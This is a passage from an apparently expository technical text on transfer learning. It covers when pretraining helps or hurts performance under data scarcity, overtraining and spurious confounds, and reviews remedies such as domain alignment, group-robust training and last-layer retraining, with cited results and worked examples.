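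Whether pretraining helps can also depend on the number of pretrained models. In *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, Boharon and Dar (2026) studied a linear model penalised for moving away from each of m pretrained models. They compared it with well-tuned ridge regression, which penalises large weights and is the best possible method without transfer in their setting. This baseline is harder to beat than the same learner started from random weights, so their "negative transfer" doesn't always mean a positive G.

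In the simplest case, where the learner knows how the tasks are related apart from random differences, transfer beats ridge regression if

v + d·s / (|d − n_p| − 1) < b·[m + (m − 1)(1 − ρ)]

Here v measures the random differences between the tasks, s is the noise in the pretraining labels, n_p is the number of pretraining examples per model, and b is the typical squared length of the correct weights. ρ is n_p/d when n_p is below d, and 1 otherwise. With d = 500, n_p = 400, v = 0.5, s = 0.3 and b = 1, the left side is 2.02. The right side is 1 for one pretrained model and 2.2 for two, so the condition holds only with two models.

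Using more models averages out their separate errors but not an error they share. A model pretrained on fewer examples than it has weights shrinks its estimate, on average, by the factor n_p/d. Boharon and Dar's correction for this factor lets the error approach the lowest possible value as the number of models grows. The correction also amplifies noise, so it can help only with more than 1 + d/n_p models, or at least three in this example.

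### Plenty of labelled data

The linear theory predicts that full fine-tuning and training from scratch give the same result once n exceeds d, because the data then determine every weight. In real networks, the starting point sometimes still affects the result.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on English text. They measured the benefit of pretraining as the extra Python a from-scratch model would need to do equally well. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as the model had. When Python was scarce, the benefit followed

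extra data = k · (Python data)^0.18 · (parameters)^0.38

where k is a constant. Ten times as much Python therefore makes the benefit only about 1.5 times as large. Relative to the Python already available, the benefit falls by a factor of 6.6.

When Python data was abundant, pretraining hurt small models instead of helping them. Models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models failed to catch up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of their size needed to get within 1% of its best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, because the pretrained weights seem to have become too rigid to adapt.

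The training settings are another possible explanation. The team had tuned them for training from scratch on text, and tried only a few other learning rates for fine-tuning, on larger models with little data. They acknowledge that with better tuning, pretraining might no longer hurt the small models, and that large models might behave differently.

A similar reversal can happen with very little data. *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) compares networks that predict how physical systems change over time. With one example trajectory of the new system, the error was 0.365 after pretraining on related physics and 0.419 from scratch, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. With 16 trajectories, the error was 0.186 with pretraining and 0.094 from scratch, so G was +0.092. How much data counts as "abundant" therefore depends on how hard the task is to learn from scratch.

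Image classification is a less clear case. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, training from scratch overtook standard ImageNet pretraining on the full CIFAR-100 dataset and on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training images | Pretrained | From scratch | G, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 95.36% | 94.08% | −1.28 |
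| CIFAR-100 | 25,600 | 75.08% | 67.75% | −7.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 78.49% | 79.42% | +0.93 |
| SVHN | 3,200 | 74.31% | 22.94% | −51.37 |
| SVHN | 6,400 | 82.63% | 83.83% | +1.20 |
| SVHN | 73,257 | 95.33% | 96.53% | +1.20 |

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since CIFAR-10 has ten times as many images per class as CIFAR-100. The pretrained networks trained only their final layer and last three blocks, while the from-scratch networks trained every layer. The frozen early layers may therefore have suited CIFAR-10 well, CIFAR-100 less well and house numbers least, which would fit the theory of mismatched features.

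The CIFAR-100 result is also uncertain, because each full-dataset score comes from a single training run and the 0.93-point gap could easily be within the variation between runs. A network pretrained on ImageNet images that were slightly altered to make it fail reached 79.51% on CIFAR-100, marginally above training from scratch. If pretraining does hurt accuracy on CIFAR-100, the effect seems to depend on the kind of pretraining.

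### Too much pretraining

Longer pretraining usually improves a network on its original task but can make the network harder to adapt. In *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?*, Gutstein, Lance and Shakkottai (2021) pretrained networks on 65 classes of living things from CIFAR-100 and saved the weights every ten epochs. They then replaced the final layer and fine-tuned each saved network on 35 classes of non-living things, with ten images per class. The network that performed best on the living things was not the best starting point for learning the non-living things.

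In a more surprising experiment, they replaced the final layer and retrained the network on the task it had just learned, again with ten images per class. The network with the best original accuracy did worse than one that started from random weights. Because the two tasks were identical, neither a confound nor a task mismatch can explain this.

The network seems to have had useful features, since it had already learned to separate these classes using 500 images of each. Training a new final layer alone should therefore have worked well. The fine-tuning itself probably caused the poor transfer. Gutstein and colleagues used settings from a recipe for training from scratch, and a lower learning rate might have preserved the features.

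The decline began when the learning rate dropped during pretraining, and delaying those drops also delayed the decline. Pretraining on a reduced dataset with 50 images per class produced little decline, but repeating every image ten times per epoch brought it back. The number of updates therefore seems to matter more than the variety of the images. The length of pretraining mattered less when fine-tuning used 50 or 250 images per class.

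Language models show a related problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. The model had improved steadily during pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on tests of reasoning and general knowledge, scoring about the same as the 1.5-trillion-token version.

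These versions came from a single pretraining run, so they were also saved at different learning rates. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by pretraining smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of each run. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Longer pretraining improved the models but also made them more fragile, and at high fine-tuning learning rates the fragility eventually outweighed the improvement.

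This fragility differs from ossification, in which a model learns too little from the new data. An overtrained model loses too much of what it knew, so a higher learning rate might harm it but help an ossified model. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less damage when training moves gradually from pretraining to instruction tuning, or when some pretraining examples remain in the training data.

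Springer and colleagues compared longer pretraining with shorter pretraining, so their results do not give G or show that OLMo-1B would have done better from random weights. They also saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

### Pretraining on random labels

Pretraining on random labels is an extreme test because the network has no real classes to learn. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) pretrained a network on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 other images. Across many settings, this usually made later training faster than starting from random weights. In two experiments that differed in the scale of the initial weights and the number of random classes, pretraining sped up later training in one and slowed it down in the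 other.

With real labels in the fine-tuning data, the pretrained networks reached lower final test accuracy than networks trained from scratch in both experiments, so G was positive even where pretraining had made training faster.

The gain in speed came largely from the early layers. Even with random labels, the first layer's weights adapt to how image patches commonly vary. Maennel and colleagues found that, in a simple network, random first-layer weights with the same variances and correlations as the pretrained ones gave almost the same gain. The slowdown seems to have come from later layers, where many ReLU units stopped activating once the task changed. Wider networks slowed down less, presumably because enough working units remained.

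Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured the gain in speed more precisely, using a seven-layer network that memorised one set of random labels and then another. After about five epochs of pretraining, each further epoch saved about one epoch of training on the second set. When they drew new random labels after every pretraining epoch, later training was slower than training from scratch. They measured only how quickly the networks fitted the training data, so the results don't show how pretraining affected test accuracy.

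Yu and Guth's experiments also show that differences between pretrained and random weights can be partly due to the size of the weights. During pretraining, the weights of the final layer grew by a factor of 23.7, and large weights can speed up later training regardless of what the network has learned. When Yu and Guth kept only the pretrained final layer and scaled its weights back to their original size, its benefit disappeared. The convolutional layers, whose weights had grown by only 14%, still helped after the same rescaling.

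### A test that separates the causes

To find out why pretraining hurts on a particular task, one can train networks from both starting points on two versions of the source data, one with the confound and one where the cue still appears but no longer predicts the label. For Dead Pixel CIFAR, the second version would place the grey pixel at random. For X-rays, it would select patients so that pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals. Erasing the cue would be a worse control because it would also change the images.

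The next test compares the networks at equal accuracy on new source images, which removes any handicap that affects source and target alike. It scores them separately on target images where the two cues point to the same answer, such as a frog with pixel 6 grey, and on target images where they point to different answers, such as a frog with pixel 8 grey. The table shows what each cause should produce, where a "gap" is the pretrained network's error minus the from-scratch network's error.

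| Cause | No confound in source: does the pretrained network match the other's source accuracy? | No confound in source: gap when cues disagree | Confound in source: gap when cues agree | Confound in source: gap when cues disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining makes the confound easier to use | Yes | About zero | About zero | Positive |
| Pretraining makes the core feature harder to use | No, or only with more labels | About zero | About zero | Positive |
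| The network inherited its reliance on the cue from the pretraining data | Usually | Positive, if the reliance survives | About zero | Positive |
| The pretrained weights are hard to train, or the settings are poor | No, or only slowly | About zero | About zero | No consistent sign |
| The pretrained network copes worse with some unrelated shift | Yes | Positive | Positive | Positive |

If one network never reaches the chosen source accuracy, the two have to be compared at a lower accuracy that both reach. These predictions are approximate because two causes can act at once. For example, a network that trains slowly might also keep relying on whichever cue it learned first.

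Suppose that, with the confound in the source, the pretrained network gets 60% of the disagreeing images wrong and the from-scratch network gets 20% wrong. Without the confound, the figures are 25% and 15%. The gap falls from 40 points to 10, so the confound accounts for 30 points. This subtraction doesn't show whether pretraining strengthened the confound or weakened the core feature. Finding out requires comparing how many labels each network needs to learn the core feature when the confound predicts nothing, a comparison missing from Dead Pixel CIFAR.

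If the pretrained network lags even without the confound, further experiments can narrow down the reason:

| Suspected cause | Change that should shrink the gap |
|---|---|
| Mismatched features | Train more of the layers |
| Ossification | Use a larger network |
| Excessive pretraining | Start from an earlier saved version |
| Random-label pretraining | Use a wider network |
| Poor settings | Tune the learning rate separately for each starting point |

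The learning rate is the easiest of these to check and should come first. Each initialisation needs its own search over the same number of rates, scored on held-out source data. That data cannot reveal a shortcut, so target results should be reported at every rate, not just the chosen one. A gap in target results that appears at only one rate is weak evidence about pretraining.

Both networks should also have the same maximum number of training steps, with checkpoints saved regularly so that they can be compared when each first reaches the same source accuracy and again at the end. The first comparison helps identify the cause, and the second gives the G that matters in practice. Scaling the random weights layer by layer to match the size of the pretrained ones would show how much of the difference comes from size alone.

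The test needs more seeds than an ordinary comparison because it subtracts one gap from another. If accuracy on disagreeing images varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between the gaps has a standard error of 4.5 points with five runs of each kind, so a true effect of 10 points would be barely detectable. With twenty runs of each kind, the standard error is 2.2 points. Repeating only the fine-tuning measures the variation for one set of pretrained weights, so a general claim about pretraining also requires several pretraining runs.

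### Scores that hide the cause

The choice of score can undo all this care. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, examined the best-known test of this kind, Geirhos and colleagues' images with conflicting shapes and textures. The usual score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that predicts the shape class for 8% of images and the texture class for 2% has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that predicts them for 80% and 20%, although the second network recognises far more.

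The same problem would arise when comparing pretrained and random weights. Suppose that, on images where the cues disagree, a pretrained network follows the core feature 40% of the time, the confound 10% and neither 50%, while for a network trained from scratch the shares are 72%, 18% and 10%. Both follow the core feature four times as often as the confound, so that ratio would not show that the pretrained network's error rate is 32 points higher (60% against 28%). The pretrained network follows the confound less often but follows neither cue far more often, which points to a general weakness. Reporting all three shares would show this difference.

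The cues also need to be equally recognisable. In Kim and colleagues' study, people often disagreed about which texture an image contained. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one cue is barely visible, a network may rely on the other only because of how the images were made. The test above should therefore first check that both networks can learn each cue when it alone predicts the label.

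Limiting the permitted answers also distorts the results. The original test counts only a small set of classes, so a network whose first choice is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if "rabbit" isn't on the list. When Kim and colleagues allowed every ImageNet class, standard convolutional networks correctly named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. Under the restriction, the figures were 20% for shape and 30% for texture.

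These choices can change conclusions about training methods. On the original images, networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes seemed to prefer shape much more than ordinary networks did. On Kim and colleagues' images, the two kinds of network had nearly the same preference, and the specially trained ones were no more sensitive to either cue. Kim and colleagues argue that this shows their test is more reliable, partly because such training was never meant to encourage the use of shape. That is reasonable, but agreement with expectations is limited evidence for a new measure.

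Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate images and scores each by how highly the network ranks the correct label:

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label)

This gives more credit for ranking the right label second than hundredth, and it keeps the two cues separate. But, like Burgert and colleagues' removal of cues, it doesn't show which cue a network follows when the two conflict. Single-cue images can therefore help show whether pretraining has weakened the core feature, but not whether the network follows the confound instead.

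## What prevents or repairs the failure?

If a confound perfectly predicts the label in the source data, neither the source data nor unlabelled target data can show which cue is right. Any remedy must therefore add other information, such as some target labels or a judgement about which parts of an image matter.

A hypothetical version of Dead Pixel CIFAR, in which the target labels follow the object instead of the grey pixel, shows why. Its labelled source images and unlabelled target images are identical to the original's, so any training method produces the same network for both versions. On the 90% of target images where the cues disagree, each answer can be right in only one version, while on the other 10% it can be right in both. The network's two target accuracies therefore add up to at most 90% + 2 × 10% = 110%. The from-scratch network that scored 99% with DANN would score at most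 11% in the hypothetical version.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, make the same argument with points in a square. Source points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, target points lie in the other two, and the label indicates whether a point is in the upper half. In the source, "left" predicts the label as well as "upper" does, but in the target "left" is always wrong.

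An imperfect confound is easier to deal with, because unlabelled target data can then help. *Importance weighting* multiplies each source example's loss by how much more common that input is in the target:

weight(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

In the two-cue example with 10% exceptions, the cues agree in half of the target examples. Source examples where they agree get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and exceptions get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted source then has the same mix of cues as the target. The weighting adds noise, since a few examples now carry much of the total weight. By the usual formula, 1,000 weighted examples have an effective sample size of about 360, or only about 40 if 1% are exceptions. With no exceptions, the method fails because the weight would be 0.5/0.

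### Making the domains look alike

Domain alignment, the approach behind DANN, looks for features that predict the source labels and have the same distribution in both domains. Its usual justification is a bound on the target error:

ε_T ≤ ε_S + δ + λ

Here ε_S and ε_T are a classifier's source and target errors. δ measures how different the domains look, as the largest change between them in how often two classifiers disagree. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier can reach.

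The proof takes three steps. Call the classifier h, and the one that reaches λ h*.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus how often the two disagree on the target.
2. They disagree on the target at most δ more often than on the source.
3. They disagree on the source at most as often as one of them is wrong there, which is no more than the sum of their source errors.

The bound is the sum of these terms. DANN reduces ε_S by training the label classifier, and reduces δ through adversarial training against the domain classifier. But λ depends on the target labels, so DANN cannot measure or control it.

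Dead Pixel CIFAR shows what can go wrong. Assume that a network can recognise both cues perfectly and fits the source without error:

| What the features keep | ε_S | δ | λ | Possible target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel and object | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 to 0.9 |
| Pixel only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object only | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Dropping either cue reduces δ to zero. If the network drops the pixel, λ rises from 0 to 0.9, but the two terms that DANN can measure are the same as if it had dropped the object. Johansson and colleagues prove that, in general, restricting a classifier to a set of features can never raise δ or lower λ.

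Alignment can also fail without dropping a cue, by matching the wrong parts of the two domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the source inputs are numbers between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5, and the target inputs are between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right, so λ is 0. Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number aligns the domains perfectly, because both then fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly. But the label is now 1 in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target, so every answer is wrong in one of the two domains and λ rises to 1.

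Alignment also causes errors when the classes have different frequencies in the two domains. If the features are perfectly aligned, a classifier gives each answer as often in the target as in the source. If half the source images show a disease but only a tenth of the target images do, a classifier that makes no errors on the source will call half the target images diseased, and at least 40% of its target answers will be wrong. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general but looser lower bound on the error, which is about 7% in this case. Siry and colleagues observed the effect on handwritten digits. The source had equal numbers of each digit, while each digit's share of the target ranged from 5% to 20%. Accuracy was 99% without alignment and 67% with DANN.

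Longer training can make transfer worse. When Zhao and colleagues used DANN to transfer between digit datasets, target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. Someone without target labels would not know when to stop training.

Weighting the source examples during alignment reduces the problem of unequal classes. With strongly shifted class frequencies, a weighting method from *Robust Domain Adaptation*, by Bouvier, Very and colleagues, scored 86.5% on digits, compared with 63.2% for DANN, and 83.8% on photographs of office objects, compared with 67.8%. But weighting does not protect against a perfect confound. If the features for Dead Pixel CIFAR keep only the object, they are equally common in both domains, so every weight is 1.

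### Cheating colour planes

Alignment can even preserve a confound that never appears in the target. *Maximal Domain Independent Representations Improve Transfer Learning* (Li, Bertino and colleagues, 2023) tested this by keeping only one of the three colour channels in each CIFAR-10 image. In the source, a share p of the images from even-numbered classes are red, and the same share from odd-numbered classes are blue. The remaining source images are red or blue at random. All target images are green. The object is the core feature, and the colour is the source-only confound, whose strength, or "bias", is p.

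Alignment can leave the colour cue in place, even though red and blue never occur in the target. The domain classifier tests only whether the features have the same distribution in both domains. As Li and colleagues explain, the network can pass this test by giving each green image a made-up "red" or "blue" signal at random, in the same proportions as in the source. The label classifier can then keep using the signal, even though it carries no information about the target labels.

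One remedy, MaxDIRep, splits the network's representation of an image into a shared part, which the label classifier uses, and a domain-specific part. A decoder must rebuild the image from both, and a penalty keeps the domain-specific part as small as possible. Most of the image's content, including whatever identifies the object, must therefore go into the shared part.

| Method | No bias | 80% bias | 90% bias | 100% bias |
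|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 62.7% | 52.2% | 42.9% | 29.1% |
| MaxDIRep | 70.4% | 68.2% | 64.1% | 34.2% |
| Training on target labels | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

MaxDIRep works well when the source data includes exceptions to the bias. At 80% bias, it loses 2.2 points compared with no bias, while DANN loses 10.5. At 100% bias, where there are no exceptions, it loses 36.2 points, slightly more than DANN's 33.6. Keeping information about the object in the shared features does not force the label classifier to use it.

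A perfect confound did less damage in another of their tests, which attached a ten-number code to pictures of clothing. The code gave the correct label in the source and a random one in the target, where the pictures were also upside down. Adding the code lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 53.6% with DANN and from 66.9% to 61.6% with MaxDIRep. So MaxDIRep can help against a perfect confound, but only if the network happens to rely on the right cue. Its requirement to preserve the image is a kind of outside knowledge that suits core features that take up much of the picture. It would probably do little for a single grey pixel, which hardly affects how well a decoder can rebuild an image.

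Labelling a few target images made much more difference. At 100% bias, it greatly improved all the methods that Li and colleagues tried. With 50 labels in total, MaxDIRep was 12 points ahead of the next best method. At 40% to 80% bias, the labels helped only slightly, presumably because the source already had plenty of exceptions to the bias.

### Building in the right knowledge

Someone who knows that a cue is irrelevant can randomise it in the source images. Siry and colleagues tried this when transferring from MNIST's white-on-black digits to SVHN's photographs of house numbers. A pretrained network scored 25% without alignment and 15% with DANN. When they gave the MNIST digits and backgrounds random colours, the DANN score rose to 60%.

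Colour was the same for every digit here, so it was not a confound. The random colours mainly prepared the network for unfamiliar images. Randomising a cue also works against a confound, because the cue then no longer predicts the source label. In Dead Pixel CIFAR, one could paste each grey pixel onto a randomly chosen photograph.

The wrong augmentation can do harm. A common way to augment CIFAR-10 is to shift each image by a few pixels, which keeps the object recognisable. In Dead Pixel CIFAR, a shift would move the grey pixel to a position that may correspond to another label.

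A network's architecture can supply knowledge too. Siry and colleagues trained networks on ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on digits they had moved, resized and rotated. Averaging the final features over all positions makes a network less sensitive to where things are. This raised accuracy from 51% to 80% without alignment and from 48% to 95% with DANN.

They also tried learning better starting weights for a classifier on top of frozen features. Ordinary pretraining optimises weights for the pretraining task, whereas their method, a form of *meta-learning*, optimises them so that subsequent training on the source leads to a low target error. It repeatedly trains a classifier on photographs of ten classes, tests it on, say, drawings of the same classes, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce the test error.

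A meta-learning method trained on 200 classes did better than the alternatives on new classes. It scored 54.2% from photographs to quick sketches, compared with 30.0% for the next best method, and 76.7% from photographs to paintings, compared with 73.1%. Ordinary pretraining on the same 200 classes usually did worse than random initialisation, so the goal of pretraining can matter as much as the data. However, meta-learning needs labelled images from the target domain for many other classes.

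### Using exceptions in the source

When the source contains exceptions to the confound, training can give them more influence. This usually requires *group labels*, which record the confound as well as the class. Waterbirds, for example, has four groups: landbirds and waterbirds, each on land and on water. The standard score is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. A high average can hide a very low worst-group score, since misclassifying every image in a group that makes up 1% of the data lowers average accuracy by only one percentage point.

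Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. *Group-robust training*, or group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group:

minimise over the weights: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

Training keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the network on the weighted loss.

In the two-cue example, giving exceptions extra weight can help. With 10% exceptions, the model that started with a preference for the object took 55 steps before the pixel contributed more than the object. If the exceptions and the other examples have equal total weight, the object no longer predicts the label, and the pixel overtakes it at step 9.

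Large networks have a problem that this small model does not. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that large networks can fit every training example, memorising the exceptions if necessary. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. They found that group-robust training needs either a stronger than usual penalty on large weights or early stopping. With one of these, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

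A penalty on large weights and early stopping may not be equivalent for a pretrained network, because the penalty gradually erases the starting weights while early stopping preserves more of them. If pretraining favours the confound, the penalty seems the better choice, although this is an inference from the simple models and not a finding of the paper.

A cheaper method retrains only the last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call it Deep Feature Reweighting. It has three steps:

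1. Train the whole network on the source in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Train a new final layer on a much smaller dataset in which all groups are equally common.

In the balanced data, the confound does not predict the label, so the new layer is unlikely to rely on it. The method assumes that the network learned the core feature in the first step, even if the original final layer gave that feature little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary training often produces features for both the object and the background.

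This assumption can fail because networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They trained the new classifier on selected features from every layer instead, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

Pretraining can also leave a network without a feature that the target task needs. In Speicher and colleagues' experiment with pasted objects, a network that had learned to ignore the objects kept too little information about them for a new final layer to classify them. Group-robust training can change every layer, so it could in principle rebuild a missing feature if the smallest group has enough examples.

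In Dead Pixel CIFAR, group-robust training on the original source would achieve nothing, because the groups in which object and pixel disagree are empty. Retraining the last layer on a small extra set containing all the pairings of object and pixel might work, though nobody seems to have tried it. The pretrained network still detected the pixel to some extent, which suggests that its features contain some of the necessary information.

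Rebalancing and pretraining can also work together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave 80% of their CIFAR-10 source images a tint specific to their class. In the target, the tints were random and every image had a black border. Pretraining and randomising the source tints each improved target accuracy, and accuracy was highest with both.

### Sixty-four photographs

A small, carefully made dataset can be better than a large confounded one. For their hair-colour task, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 32 photographs of women from CelebA and used an image-editing model to make a copy of each, changing blond hair to non-blond or the reverse. They kept only the edits within the hair region, so age, expression and background are the same in each pair and cannot predict the label.

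A pretrained CLIP network fine-tuned on these 64 images was both accurate and robust, whereas the same network fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs were also robust, but they needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy and were worse at applying what they had learned from images of women to images of men.

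Choosing 64 unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, worked almost as well as using the edited pairs.

The result depended on more than the 64 images. The team chose the training settings by averaging over 32 small datasets drawn from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images. CLIP also started with a classifier built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so the 64 images only had to improve a network that could already do the task to some extent.

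Because the person's sex never varies in a dataset of women, training on it also does not directly push the network to unlearn an existing link between sex and hair colour. Results here were still good, but this could matter for a network whose pretraining had created a strong link. Adding men with both hair colours would be safer. Wang and Russakovsky's work on overwriting inherited bias likewise relied on source data in which the old association was weaker.

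### How much of the pretrained network to keep

Freezing features or fine-tuning lightly preserves more of what a model learned in pretraining, whether useful or harmful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that partly fine-tuned networks are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, though usually less accurate on the source. In their test with a spurious tint, a low learning rate or short training gave CLIP substantial effective robustness but lowered accuracy on both source and target. Training a new final layer first and then the whole network, a common compromise, gave no extra protection against the tint.

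Another option is to average a fine-tuned network with the original CLIP classifier, which has never seen the confounded source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this can help even when the source is biased. Averaging would not help in Dead Pixel CIFAR, where the original network's tendency to rely on objects is the problem.

When pretraining favours the confound, one can reset some layers to random weights before fine-tuning. Resetting the final layer may not be enough, because a fresh final layer can still rely on the object if the object features are strong, as in the two-cue example. Resetting deeper layers should weaken those features, but the network also loses useful features and needs more data to relearn them. Meftah and colleagues' PretRand avoids some of this loss by adding random units while keeping the pretrained ones. Another possible solution, suggested by Lu and colleagues'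 edited images, is to change the pretraining itself.

Training from scratch discards everything learned in pretraining. It is a good remedy when a randomly initialised network learns the core feature easily and there is enough labelled data, as in Dead Pixel CIFAR. With fewer labels, losing the useful pretrained features can do more harm than good. Training from scratch is also the wrong remedy when randomly initialised networks tend to rely on the confound, as they did on the CIFAR-10 images with blur filters.

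A few target labels can help to choose between the two networks. One can train both, run them on unlabelled target images and label only some of the images on which they disagree. In Dead Pixel CIFAR, a single such label would be enough if one network had learned a perfect rule using the pixel and the other a perfect rule using the object. Real networks are less consistent. Suppose exactly one network is right on each image where they disagree, and the better network is right on 80% of these images. With nine labels, the better network has about a 98% chance of being right more often than the other. This shows only which network is better, and both may still make many errors on images where they agree.
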